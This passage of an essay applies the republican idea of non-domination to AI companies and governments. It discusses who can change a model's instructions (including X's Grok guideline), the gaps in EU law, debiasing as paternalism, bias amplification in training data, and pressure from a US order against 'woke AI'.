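*Digital Domination* (2025) applies the republican idea to AI, arguing that algorithms can influence people's thinking without their noticing, that those people have little power over the algorithms, and that companies are too international and move too fast for states to hold them accountable. To show this, investigators have to find out who can change a model's instructions, and whether the people affected can discover the change, object to it and have it reversed. They don't need evidence about motives or past abuses.

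X could write its guideline for Grok without asking its users. Outsiders could trace Grok's bias to the guideline because X publishes Grok's instructions, but they had no power to remove it. Tsirtsis and colleagues also argue that European law provides little protection. The AI Act has special requirements for systems that their makers intend to influence elections, but these features are not intended for that. The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to reduce "systemic risks", but it is unclear whether a court would count a slanted explanation as one.

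In *Epistemic Paternalism via Conceptual Engineering*, Kitsik (2022) argues that people could reasonably object when others shape their concepts without consulting them, even to improve their thinking, because this violates their sovereignty over their own beliefs. The same objection applies when developers try to weaken a model's association between nurses and women. Users may welcome the change, but they have no say in it. Rudolph and colleagues point out that developers have to decide what counts as bias and when to remove it.

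However, the republican argument also depends on what a company can do. If Cappelen is right that nobody can steer the meaning of a word, then no company has unchecked power to do so. Companies clearly can change what their models write, often with few checks, and the experiments on opinion suggest that they could use this to move some users' views. The republican case is therefore strong for framing and plausible for opinions, but for meaning it needs evidence that companies can control what words mean, which nobody yet has.

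### Users and governments

Defenders of the companies can reply that users shape the models too. Models learn from text people wrote, and preference training rewards answers people like. If most of that text calls discounts for pensioners fair, a model will tend to do the same. But models can amplify patterns in their training data. Rudolph and colleagues cite a collection of images in which cooking was 33% more likely to involve women than men. A model trained on those images increased the disparity to 68%.

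This kind of influence also doesn't give users a check on companies' power. A resident whose letters end up in the training text has contributed a tiny amount to the model, can't tell what difference it made and can't make the company change anything. Switching to a competitor puts some pressure on a company, but less if the competitor's model gives similar answers. The reply is therefore a stronger argument that companies don't fully control how their models affect language than that users can hold companies to account.

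Governments, as well as companies, can have power over the models. A writer in The New Republic argues, citing the Brennan Center, that a US government order against "woke AI" is so vague that it acts as a constant threat, and that companies do more than it requires to avoid the risk of violating it. If so, the government can influence what models write without punishing anyone, while users gain no more say over the models.
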